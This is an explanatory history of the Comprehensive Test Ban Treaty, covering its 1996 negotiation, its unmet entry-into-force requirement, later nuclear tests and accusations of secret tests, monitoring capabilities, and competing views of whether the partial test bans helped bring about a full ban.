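The negotiators also argued over how much the International Data Centre should do. The United States wanted it to process the recordings and leave all interpretation to governments, which would have suited the few countries able to analyse so much data. Germany sided with the poorer delegations, which wanted the centre to do more. Under the compromise, the centre screens events by standard criteria, filters data at a member's request and offers technical help, but members still decide for themselves whether a country has broken the treaty.

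Any member can request an on-site inspection, using evidence from the IMS and from its own satellites and other national technical means. At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must then vote in favour. The United States had wanted an easier procedure but accepted this one in August 1996, fearing that China might otherwise refuse to sign. Under the terms discussed in the late 1970s, a country under suspicion could have refused an inspection. The CTBT gives it no veto, but friendly council members can help it by abstaining. The first review conference would meet ten years after the treaty enters into force.

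The basic ban copies the wording of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and the withdrawal clause follows the same model. The verification provisions draw much less on the partial treaties. The seismic network grew out of the experts' trials. Johnson traces the arguments over inspections to the US-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 and to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the same conference had just finished.

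### Why 44 countries must ratify

The rule on entry into force broke with earlier practice. The 1963 treaty had needed three ratifications and the Non-Proliferation Treaty 43. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65, from any countries. These rules were meant to get a treaty working and then draw in the countries that had stayed out.

Australia and Japan, among others, wanted the treaty to take effect once a set number of states had ratified it. The United States wanted to require ratification by the five nuclear powers as well. Britain, Russia and China insisted on adding India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear programmes but had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan also wanted India to be bound by the test ban, and Egypt wanted the same for Israel.

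That made eight countries essential, but the treaty could hardly name only those eight. In March 1996 Britain proposed a formula that would have covered few other countries. Egypt and other governments feared that it would legitimize India, Israel and Pakistan as nuclear powers, and India and Israel did not want to be singled out. The drafters therefore looked for a neutral criterion that would include all eight.

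Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks that year, proposed in his draft of 28 May that the treaty take effect only after ratification by the 37 countries that would host a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory. He later said he had meant the list as a placeholder, but Russia promptly said it was satisfied, and China and Pakistan agreed. India responded on 26 June by withdrawing its stations from the network.

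Two days later Ramaker replaced the list with one of countries that were participating in the newly enlarged Geneva conference on 18 June and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having research or power reactors. All 44 of these Annex 2 states must ratify before the treaty can enter into force. If they have not done so within three years, the countries that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement. On 20 June Ramaker had offered a way around it, under which 75 ratifications could have brought the treaty into force after five years, but Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected the proposal.

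India had been moving away from the treaty since January. The Acronym Institute reported at the time that India had submitted papers tying entry into force to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the nuclear powers were certain to reject. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said India could not accept limits on its capability while others refused to eliminate their weapons. Many delegates suspected that India wanted to keep its own option to test, and there had been reports of preparations at its test site. But India's complaint about unequal treatment had some basis, because the final text bound the five nuclear powers not to test but did not require them to disarm.

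The British ambassador, Michael Weston, defended making the treaty depend on India, even though India had said it would refuse to sign. He argued that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would sign and leave India isolated. That June, George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia, warned that the rule would only inflame Indian politics and delay the treaty. After Clinton raised the matter at a summit in France, London told Weston to be more flexible, but by then the text was nearly finished.

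It is uncertain whether a looser rule would have led Russia or China to reject the treaty. Dutch officials said that both had threatened to reject any draft without the eight. But Johnson cites a former American official who remembered a message from Moscow suggesting that the five could conclude a treaty among themselves and open it to others later. If the official was right, Ramaker had more room to loosen the rule than he knew. In July the United States decided to support the text as it stood because it feared that reopening it would unravel everything. It then angered India further by reopening the text for China's inspection vote.

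In August India used the Geneva conference's consensus rule to block the treaty. UNODA's *History of the Treaty* records India's complaint that the entry-into-force rule was without precedent. With Iran's support, India also blocked a report on the talks, even though the report did not include the treaty text. On 22 August, moments before the session closed, Belgium's ambassador used a speech of thanks to ask the conference to issue the treaty as an official document, and nobody objected in time. Australia then took that document to the United Nations General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

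The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it. Pakistan voted in favour but would not sign until its regional situation allowed. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign, and that the treaty would never enter into force with this article in it. Two weeks later Clinton was the first to sign, using the pen Kennedy had used to sign the 1963 treaty.

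## 1996 to 2026: a treaty that has not entered into force

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) enters into force only when all 44 Annex 2 states have ratified it. Thirty years after it opened for signature, nine of those ratifications are still missing. Even so, only three countries have openly tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and none of them had signed the treaty.

### India and Pakistan, May 1998

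India set off three nuclear devices under the Rajasthan desert on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. Pakistan announced five explosions on 28 May and a sixth two days later. The Security Council condemned both countries, and the United States and Japan imposed sanctions. Both governments then promised to stop testing, and neither has tested since.

The rule that made India's ratification essential probably did not cause the Indian tests. The party that ordered them had wanted an openly nuclear India for decades, and an earlier government had prepared a test in late 1995, before negotiators wrote the rule. The rule's British defenders had hoped it would lead Pakistan to sign and leave India isolated, but Pakistan did not sign.

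India said that its first three devices included a hydrogen bomb and had a combined yield of almost 60 kilotons. Foreign seismologists estimated well under half that. No foreign station is known to have recorded the two devices India tested on 13 May, which it put at less than a kiloton together, and outsiders knew of those tests only because India announced them.

### The Senate votes no

Britain and France ratified the treaty in April 1998. President Clinton had sent it to the Senate in September 1997, but Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up until Clinton submitted two unrelated agreements, on missile defence and on climate. Democrats spent two years demanding a vote. On 30 September 1999 Trent Lott, the Republican leader, offered them a vote within two weeks. By then opponents had quietly collected more than the 34 votes they needed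 to defeat the treaty.

Supporters realised too late that they had been trapped into a vote they would lose. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, and Clinton also asked for one, but changing the schedule required the consent of every senator, and a few Republicans refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. It fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed, and only four Republicans voted for it.

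Opponents argued that nobody yet knew whether the United States could maintain its weapons without tests. The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified that the Stockpile Stewardship Program was going well, but would not promise that it could always replace testing. Opponents also doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests. Ten days before the vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Some senators objected that the treaty did not define a nuclear explosion, so Russia might allow itself experiments that the United States gave up. Six former defense secretaries opposed a permanent ban.

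Supporters answered that the United States had carried out more tests than any other country and would keep that advantage if everyone stopped. They said that tests too small to detect would teach an experienced country little and an inexperienced one even less, and that the treaty would add monitoring stations abroad and inspections to existing American intelligence. If stewardship failed, Clinton's sixth safeguard allowed the United States to withdraw from the treaty. The serving Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. The United States had also not tested for seven years, so it already bore most of the ban's disadvantages without having the right to inspect anyone.

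The supporters have so far been right about stewardship. The laboratories have vouched for the arsenal every year since without a nuclear explosion. The objection about small tests has held up better and is now the main point of dispute.

In 1963, promises to the military were enough to get a test ban through the Senate. Clinton's promises won over the Joint Chiefs but not the Senate. The laboratories could keep testing underground under the earlier treaty, but ratifying this one meant trusting a replacement for testing that was only five years old. Party politics also hurt the treaty's chances. President George W. Bush later opposed ratification but kept the testing pause, and President Obama promised to seek ratification but never asked for a vote.

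### What runs without the treaty in force

In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna to prepare the monitoring system. The commission, usually called the CTBTO after the organization it is meant to become, has in practice run the system for most of the years since. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Kommersant in November 2026 that the finished International Monitoring System (IMS) would have 337 facilities, which is the 321 stations in the treaty plus 16 laboratories. Most already send recordings to the data centre in Vienna, which passes them on to the signatories. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, considers the network more effective than the negotiators expected.

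States also hold conferences on speeding up the treaty's ratification, usually every two years. The first ended in Vienna five days before the Senate vote. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, the most recent to do so was Indonesia, in 2012.

Under the general law of treaties, signatories also have a weaker legal duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) reports that the five recognized nuclear powers stated in September 2016 that a nuclear test would do this, and that the Security Council took note of their statement in resolution 2310, which 42 states sponsored. A government can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to ratify, but no signatory, including the United States after 1999, has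 formally done so.

On-site inspection is the main part that has to wait for the treaty to enter into force. The Executive Council must approve a member's request for an inspection, and the council will not exist until then. For now the commission can only practise, and it held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and in Jordan in 2014, and a third in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, as Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports. About 250 people took part, and the organizers shipped in some 150 tonnes of equipment.

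In Namibia, one team played the inspectors, and others played the inspected government and the countries that had asked for the inspection. The organizers had used no nuclear material and had hidden evidence of an imaginary test in an area of about 900 square kilometres, according to Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*. A circle of that size has a radius of 17 kilometres, which is within the range of error when analysts locate an event from seismic data alone, so real inspectors would often have to search an area this large. Floyd told Kommersant that Russian experts took part.

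### Six tests in North Korea

North Korea's six nuclear tests, all at a site in the country's mountainous north-east, are the monitoring system's only repeated trial on real nuclear tests. The magnitudes below are the CTBTO's. The yields come from the formula for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons), so they depend on the assumption that Korean rock behaves in the same way.

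| Date | Magnitude | Rough yield, kilotons | Radioactive gas at IMS stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 | Xenon in northern Canada, two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 | Xenon in Japan, almost eight weeks later |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 | No clear detection |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 | No clear detection |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 | No clear detection |

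Most published estimates are somewhat higher. For the last test, which North Korea said was a hydrogen bomb, they range from about 100 to 250 kilotons.

The first test was the most informative about the network. Twenty-two of the IMS's seismic stations recorded it, even though the system was only a little over half built and the explosion was probably smaller than the one-kiloton test its designers had aimed to detect. In 2009, 61 stations recorded a larger explosion. Seismologists easily distinguished all six tests from earthquakes.

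The gas results were less consistent. Xenon is stronger evidence of a nuclear test than a seismic signal, because a conventional explosion does not produce it, but good containment can keep it underground for weeks or permanently. No station detected any xenon from North Korea's 2009 test. This mattered little, because the seismic evidence was very clear and North Korea had openly acknowledged the test. After a small explosion that nobody admitted, analysts might have only a weak seismic signal.

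Governments learned of every North Korean nuclear test within hours but could not stop the next one. The Security Council responded with sanctions, and North Korea has not conducted a nuclear test since 2017.

### Russia takes back its ratification

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. In October 2023 President Putin suggested revoking the ratification, the Russian parliament voted unanimously to do so, and he signed the law on 2 November. He said Russia would "mirror" the position of the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it. The Russian government said that it remained a signatory, would keep its monitoring stations running and would test only if the United States tested first. According to Kommersant, Moscow blames the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force.

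The complaint is accurate, but American ratification alone would not have brought the treaty into force. China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Together with the United States and Russia, these are the nine states whose ratifications are still needed. The treaty now has 188 signatures and, by Kommersant's count, 179 ratifications.

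Russia's step changed little in practice, because the treaty was not in force. But it showed that a state can reverse its ratification, which makes the nine missing ratifications harder to collect, since each has to last until the final one arrives. The older, narrower treaties are in force. If the United States and Russia resumed testing, the Limited Test Ban Treaty would still require them to test underground, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty would still limit their weapon tests to 150 kilotons.

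### Charges about very small tests

In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to its testing moratorium. American compliance reports have repeated the charge since, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by Rodgers and Bermudez for CSIS, a Washington research institute. In August 2019 the State Department also expressed concern about China, saying it had probably carried out "multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The department did not accuse China of breaking the ban. Russia and China deny conducting secret tests.

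These charges concern experiments in which a nuclear chain reaction may sustain itself only for an instant. The zero-yield standard forbids them but allows subcritical experiments. The two can look the same from thousands of kilometres away, because ordinary explosive may supply most of the energy in both. The distinction is clear in physics and the five powers agree on it in words, so Rodgers and Bermudez go a little far in calling it more political than technical in practice. But the five powers lack a way to show each other which side of the line an experiment was on.

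On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing, he had told the Department of War (his administration's name for the Defense Department) to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". It was not clear what he had ordered. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it constantly runs tests without nuclear explosions. Some listeners thought Trump meant missiles, and later remarks by his vice president and defense secretary did not settle the question. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. That same week Putin told his officials to prepare proposals on possible Russian tests.

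"On an equal basis" could mean several things. If Russia and China run tiny experiments in tunnels, an equal American response would also be tiny, and the public would probably never notice it. A return to explosions of many kilotons would go far beyond anything Washington accuses the others of doing. Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use their own tests to catch up. Rodgers and Bermudez agree, because the United States already has data from 1,054 tests and the others have more to learn.

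### 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear explosions, one of them on 22 June 2020. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its duty as a signatory. DiNanno also said China had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to muffle its explosions.

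Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, said the event had taken place at 9:18 Greenwich time near China's Lop Nur test site, with a magnitude of about 2.75. The public evidence for it comes mainly from one seismic station in Kazakhstan.

How large a test would that be? Liang does not give a conversion, but the Semipalatinsk formula offers a rough one:

log₁₀(yield) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

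which is about five tons. The formula comes from much larger explosions, so the true figure could easily be a few times higher or lower. If China muffled the test, the real yield was greater. Liang takes the likely reduction from the National Academies' 2012 study, which gave a factor of 70 as the best on record, for a test in salt, and expected only 20 to 40 in harder rock. An apparent five tons would then mean 100 to 200 tons in rock, or 350 in salt.

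Rodgers and Bermudez describe Lop Nur as a salt lake well suited to decoupling, while Liang reports that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock. Liang's account fits the tunnels better, since they run into hills north of the lake. In either case, the signal is compatible with the American claim of "hundreds of tons", but also with a conventional blast of a few tons or a small earthquake.

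A cavity large enough to hide the test would have been possible to excavate. By the rule the Berkner panel worked out in 1959, a 200-ton test needs a cavity of about 30,000 cubic metres if the rock can withstand 50 atmospheres. That is a sphere less than 40 metres across, which is a big excavation but much smaller than the one the panel imagined for a 20-kiloton test.

China called the charge "completely groundless," accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests, and urged the United States to recommit to the moratorium. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) includes a similar Chinese denial from the same period.

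Three outside bodies have looked at the evidence. On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd said that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. On 17 February he added that it had recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, and that these data alone were not enough to identify the cause with confidence. His second statement is consistent with the first but much less reassuring.

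NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time Yeaw gave. Its compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Explosions often produce that pattern, but some earthquakes can also appear to, especially when analysts have good data from only one station. NORSAR could not determine the exact location, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

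Rodgers and Bermudez of CSIS compared satellite pictures of the northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This counts only slightly against the charge, because China could have dug a cavity long before March and the pictures covered only one part of a large site. They also searched public earthquake lists and found no event at Lop Nur that day, but an event this weak could easily be missing from them. They concluded that the public evidence neither supports nor disproves the charge, and that American intelligence may hold better evidence.

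They also suggest why China might have run such an experiment. It may have wanted to check that a warhead would not explode by accident, to develop smaller or less powerful weapons, or to learn what another country's muffled test would look like. A safety experiment might also have released more energy than its designers intended, as happened to the United States in the 1950s.

### What 500 tons means

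Floyd said the IMS can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more. This is half the yield its designers aimed to detect, and it is a cautious figure for the network as a whole. In favourable places, stations pick up far smaller events. According to a 2020 Livermore laboratory report that Liang quotes, the network might detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of old tests.

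To identify an event they have detected, analysts want clear recordings from several directions. Too few stations recorded the June 2020 event clearly. By the formula used above, a 500-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2. Its ground motion would be about thirty times as strong as that of the June 2020 event, and many stations would record it.

The figure also assumes that nobody muffles, or "decouples", the explosion. Under the National Academies' factors for hard rock, a perfectly decoupled test of 10 to 20 kilotons could look like one of 500 tons. But the tester would need an enormous cavity, would have to rely on untested theory about how the rock would behave, and could still leak radioactive gas through a crack. A decoupled test of a few hundred tons is much more plausible.

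Such tests would have some military value. The National Academies concluded that explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield weapons, and that those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its implosion designs. If the June 2020 event was an experiment that barely reached a self-sustaining reaction, China would have learned less from it.

Inspectors at the site might resolve a question that seismic data cannot, and Floyd has used the case to argue for bringing the treaty into force. But the United States, which makes the accusation, and China, which denies it, are among the nine states preventing it from entering into force.

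### From accusations to site visits

On 30 September 2026 the United States detonated a large charge of conventional explosive in an underground chamber in Nevada to learn how to recognize the kind of test it says China conducted. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, describes instruments for ground motion, very low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals, and tracer gases to show what might leak out. Matthew Napoli, one of its deputy heads, said the chamber was 300 metres down, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in October. The data should help with the gap the National Academies complained of in 2012, although a chemical charge cannot reproduce everything about a nuclear one.

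The two governments have meanwhile begun to discuss visiting each other's nuclear sites. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), relying on a CNN source, reports that China first raised the idea in meetings during 2026 and that the discussions covered the US Energy Department's national laboratories and equivalent Chinese facilities. The Trump administration is now pushing for the visits, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Sputnik, drawing on Western press accounts, reports that the administration is also willing to discuss visits to test sites, but China still refuses any talks that might limit its growing arsenal. Trump and President Xi did not discuss the visits when they met in September.

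The Arms Control Association and other private groups had already proposed voluntary checks at test sites at the treaty's 2005 conference, where some governments called them premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, said that the United States was open to letting foreign observers bring radiation detectors to its subcritical experiments if other countries did the same. A detector close to the experiment can pick up the burst of neutrons and gamma rays from a self-sustaining reaction, which a distant seismometer cannot. Such visits would not need the treaty to be in force, but they would cover only the experiments that a government chose to show, and a government could still cheat in another tunnel.

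By early December 2026 no country had openly resumed nuclear test explosions. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the General Assembly in August that "even contemplating such a course is dangerous", according to Lederer. In November Floyd warned that one test could set off a "domino effect", as Sputnik reported.

If Trump insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the nuclear powers agree to permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, and let others monitor them. They admit that this would weaken the ban somewhat but prefer it to unlimited secret testing. The Pentagon wanted this limit in 1995, but the negotiators rejected it in favour of zero. The limit would permit many of the explosions that the National Academies considered useful for improving weapons. It would also not be easy to police, because observers would have to tell 400 tons from 600, much as American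 seismologists in the 1980s had to tell 140 kilotons from 170.

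## Did the partial bans help or delay the full ban? The competing explanations

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) came thirty-three years after the Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT). People who took part in the talks, or studied them, disagree about how the partial bans affected progress toward a full ban. Some see the partial bans as steps toward it, and others as substitutes for it. Still others think wider politics, above all the end of the Cold War, decided the outcome. Several of the best-placed witnesses held more than one of these views.

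### Stepping stones

Waldegrave (1989), a minister at the British Foreign Office, gave the fullest version of the stepping-stone view in *The Partial Test-Ban Treaty*. He conceded that the 1963 treaty had hardly slowed the design of new warheads and that some people saw it as little more than a "clean air act", but he argued that clean air was worth having and that the treaty's main value was political. It followed years of crises, from Berlin to Cuba, and gave both sides experience of arms talks. Over the next thirteen years they agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the first limits on long-range missiles and missile defences, and the two yield treaties. He blamed the later setbacks on Soviet interventions in Angola, Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

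George Bunn, an American who wrote a book on arms negotiations with the Russians, saw a more direct connection between the partial and full bans in an encyclopedia entry on the LTBT. He wrote that leaving out underground tests removed the dispute over inspections, and that later efforts to extend the ban underground produced the 1996 treaty.

The promise in the 1963 treaty's preamble also gave other governments something to demand. According to Peace Magazine's *Bold New Conference for Test Ban by Amending Existing Treaty*, the missing full ban was the outstanding issue at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences of 1975, 1980 and 1985. The magazine was accusing the nuclear powers of hypocrisy, but its point also supports the stepping-stone view. The nuclear powers had to explain every five years why they had not kept the promise, and in 1995 they needed votes from the governments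 they had disappointed.

Waldegrave had his own reason to praise gradual progress, because he was arguing against a proposal to amend the LTBT into a full ban. He thought the proposal went "too far too fast", and he expected the West to need underground tests for the foreseeable future. His history may still be right, even though his government was using the LTBT to argue against a full ban.

### Substitutes

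Alva Myrdal headed Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. In *New Roads to Disarmament*, Myrdal (1967) called the 1963 ban the greatest disarmament success so far, though she considered it a brake on the arms race and not yet disarmament. She mainly objected that the superpowers then gave unconditional support only to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restrained other countries. Three other measures under discussion would have restrained the superpowers themselves: a full test ban, an end to the production of bomb material, and limits on missiles and missile defences.

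She thought a full test ban would stop new countries from getting the bomb and also bind the nuclear powers. Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* explains that she wanted it first because it would share the obligations more equally. She probably overestimated its effect on new nuclear states, since a country could build a simple bomb without testing it. But her general suspicion, that great powers choose the limits that constrain them least, applies to the test bans too. Her suspicion had hardened by 1976, when she published a book accusing the United States of sabotaging several major openings for disarmament, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Game of Disarmament*.

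Others made this charge against the LTBT itself. On the treaty's tenth anniversary, SIPRI (1973) called the promise to end all tests "a dead letter". Kimball and Boese think the treaty unexpectedly weakened both public pressure and government efforts for a full ban, because it removed the most visible part of the arms race. Solly Zuckerman, Harold Macmillan's former chief scientific adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that talks meant to stop the arms race had ended in a treaty that let it continue. He also claimed that testing then became far more frequent, but this was an overstatement, since the combined number of American and Soviet tests rose only slightly from one decade to the next.

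Glenn Seaborg is a better witness, because he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Kennedy. His account suggests that a treaty can be a step forward and still make the next one harder to reach. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, he wrote that Kennedy's safeguards may have won over the Joint Chiefs, but "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". According to a summary of his 1981 book, *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, he still considered the treaty a major diplomatic step and ended the book with a plea for a full ban.

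Critics also saw the testing talks of the late 1980s as a substitute for a full ban. Faille (1989), in *Partial Test Ban Treaty Amendment Conference Is ... On!*, quotes Senator Edward Kennedy, who said the talks were meant to "create the illusion of purposeful activity" and deflect pressure for a ban.

### Outside politics

Myrdal also gave a political explanation in her 1967 speech, arguing that disarmament measures depend on political changes more than people generally admit. The LTBT followed the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis, although the crisis had nothing to do with fallout from nuclear tests. A more logical response would have been to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to new countries and territories. She guessed that governments signed a test ban because it was the agreement they had come closest to finishing. If she was right, governments can sign an agreement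 only once tensions ease, and their earlier work determines which one they sign.

Soviet policy under Gorbachev fits the political explanation well. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article, notes that he paused testing and let in American seismometers, and lists these steps alongside the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, a promised cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Test-ban diplomacy cannot explain the troop cuts, so something broader was changing Soviet policy. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995) says that the end of the Cold War made conditions for a full ban look "propitious", but also stresses the coming vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

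The end of the Cold War could have helped bring about the full ban by building trust or by weakening one side. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that in START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the American view of stability prevailed over the Soviet view rather than being reconciled with it. The test ban fits that pattern less easily, because Moscow had pressed for a full ban since 1985 and Washington had refused one. If the stronger side had dictated terms in 1991, testing would have continued.

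"Politics" is also too vague an explanation for the end of the 1977 to 1980 talks, because sources disagree about the cause. Waldegrave blames Soviet behaviour abroad, and the Acronym Institute blames the elections of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. Zuckerman, relying on the memoirs of Herbert York, Carter's chief negotiator, blames officials. York wrote that Victor Macklen of the British defence ministry "was adamantly opposed to a test-ban" and coordinated his tactics with like-minded Americans. The order of events supports York at least in part, because Carter was already putting off hard decisions to keep the support of senior officers before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and before Reagan was elected.

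Zuckerman concluded that leaders have to want a treaty and take charge of their officials. He contrasted the test-ban talks with the agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate these missiles without any earlier partial limit on them, and officials then drafted a treaty with detailed inspections in barely a year.

But York himself doubted that another president should push hard for a full ban. In a passage that Waldegrave quotes, he wrote that doing so in Carter's time had made it harder to get other agreements he thought much more valuable, such as limits on missiles. Both supporters and critics of the partial bans tend to overlook this risk of pursuing a full ban.

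### What the theory of gradual agreements adds

Governments have mostly kept the test bans they signed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, warn against inferring that governments would also keep a stricter ban, because governments choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to break. They compare treaties to school orchestras that rehearse less and make no more mistakes, but may have chosen easier music.

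The paper therefore measures the depth of a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty is more tempting to break, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. In the paper's model, two countries agree to cut tariffs, and each could gain by cheating once before the other retaliates. The treaty holds if

gain from cheating ≤ loss per period of retaliation × (d + d² + … + dᵀ)

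where T is the number of periods that retaliation lasts and d discounts later losses. With the paper's value of d = 0.95, the sum in brackets is 1.85 for two periods and 19 for retaliation that never ends. In the worked example, two periods are enough to protect a 5 percent tariff cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

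The LTBT was shallow for the United States, which was already testing mostly underground, and deeper for the Soviet Union, which was not. Both countries complied with the main ban. They complied much less well with the rule against debris crossing borders, which was hard to follow when testing underground and which nobody enforced. This is close to what the theory predicts. The paper's own example of an ambitious arms treaty is the Washington naval agreement after the First World War, which limited warships and which several members broke.

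The CTBT also fits in one respect, since it requires more than the LTBT and provides for inspections, which the LTBT did not. But a treaty's depth varies by country. The CTBT made permanent a halt that Britain and France had already begun, but it was very demanding for India, which wanted to keep the option to test.

Downs and his colleagues also suggest starting with a few committed members, claiming that agreements "that start out small will tend to become deeper" than those that begin with many (quoted in Gilligan 2004). Gilligan explains their reasoning using the six founders of the European Economic Community, who could integrate further because they left out less willing countries.

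The evidence from trade is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a conference paper, finds that the world trade agreements affected trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect faded as others joined. That supports keeping a group small, but not the hope that it will add members and deepen its commitments at the same time. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states must choose between a demanding agreement and a broad one.

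The test bans mostly did the opposite of what this theory recommends. Three governments wrote the LTBT, but they limited its terms to what their own militaries would accept and then invited every other country to join. The yield treaties had only two members, but they were the two countries with the most testing to give up. The countries that most wanted a full ban, such as Sweden and Mexico, had no tests to stop, so a strict treaty among them would not have prevented any explosions. The talks of 1977 to 1980 came closest to the recommended approach, because three nuclear powers discussed stopping all their tests for a few years without France and China. The CTBT was furthest from it, because its entry into force depends on the least willing countries.

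### Timing, methods and concessions

Eleven years passed between the LTBT and the first yield treaty, two more before the treaty on peaceful explosions, and then twenty before the CTBT. If each partial ban had made the next step easier, these intervals should have become shorter. Waldegrave could answer that the LTBT led to agreements on other subjects in the meantime. That is possible, but if every later agreement counts as a result of the LTBT, his claim is almost impossible to disprove.

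The substitution view predicts long gaps, but it explains the early 1990s less well. If partial limits satisfy the demand for a ban, bringing the two yield treaties into force in December 1990 should have eased the pressure on the testing states for another long period. Instead, the United States carried out its last test less than two years later.

The political explanation accounts best for timing. The three governments signed the LTBT after the Cuban crisis, and the yield treaties came during the détente of the 1970s. The downing of the U-2 wrecked the 1960 talks, and the invasion of Afghanistan ended most of the remaining hope for the talks of the late 1970s. But better relations do not explain what governments put in a treaty. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missiles and missile defences, but not nuclear testing. Two years later they agreed to cap the yield of tests at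 a level that most of their tests already met.

On the stepping-stone view, methods and people should also have carried over from the partial bans to the full ban, and some did. The CTBT's basic ban and its withdrawal clause follow the LTBT, and some of the Soviet negotiators of 1977 had worked on the treaty on peaceful explosions. The monitoring network, however, came mainly from the Group of Scientific Experts, which Sweden had proposed. In her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence*, Myrdal (1982) recalled getting the Swedish government to pay for a seismic station at Hagfors that monitored underground tests and published the results. Non-nuclear states did much of the work that made a full ban verifiable, and they did it outside the partial treaties.

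What American opponents of a full ban received at each stage tells more.

| Limit | What the military and the laboratories obtained |
|---|---|
| LTBT, 1963 | A promise of continuing underground tests |
| Yield treaties, signed 1974 and 1976 | Time to finish large tests, and tests up to 150 kilotons |
| Yield treaties, ratified 1990 | The Senate's endorsement of continued testing |
| American law of 1992 | At most 15 more tests, with an end date |
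| CTBT, 1995–1996 | Money to maintain weapons without tests, and a promise to consider withdrawal if that failed |

Up to 1990, each new limit came with new support for testing below it, which is the best evidence that the partial bans entrenched the testing they allowed. In the 1990s the government began to offer the laboratories an alternative to nuclear tests. The earlier treaties do not explain that change. The end of the Cold War and advances in computing explain it better, because the first reduced the demand for new warheads and the second made the alternative more credible.

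### If the three governments had signed a full ban in 1963

Even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed in the spring of 1963 on five inspections a year and on what inspectors could do, the Senate would probably have rejected a full ban. The Joint Chiefs supported the LTBT only in return for underground tests, which a full ban would have forbidden. Their chairman, Maxwell Taylor, was wavering even on the LTBT. According to Seaborg's notes, published by Arms Control Wonk, Taylor suggested on 9 July that the government study again whether a ban on atmospheric tests was to America's advantage.

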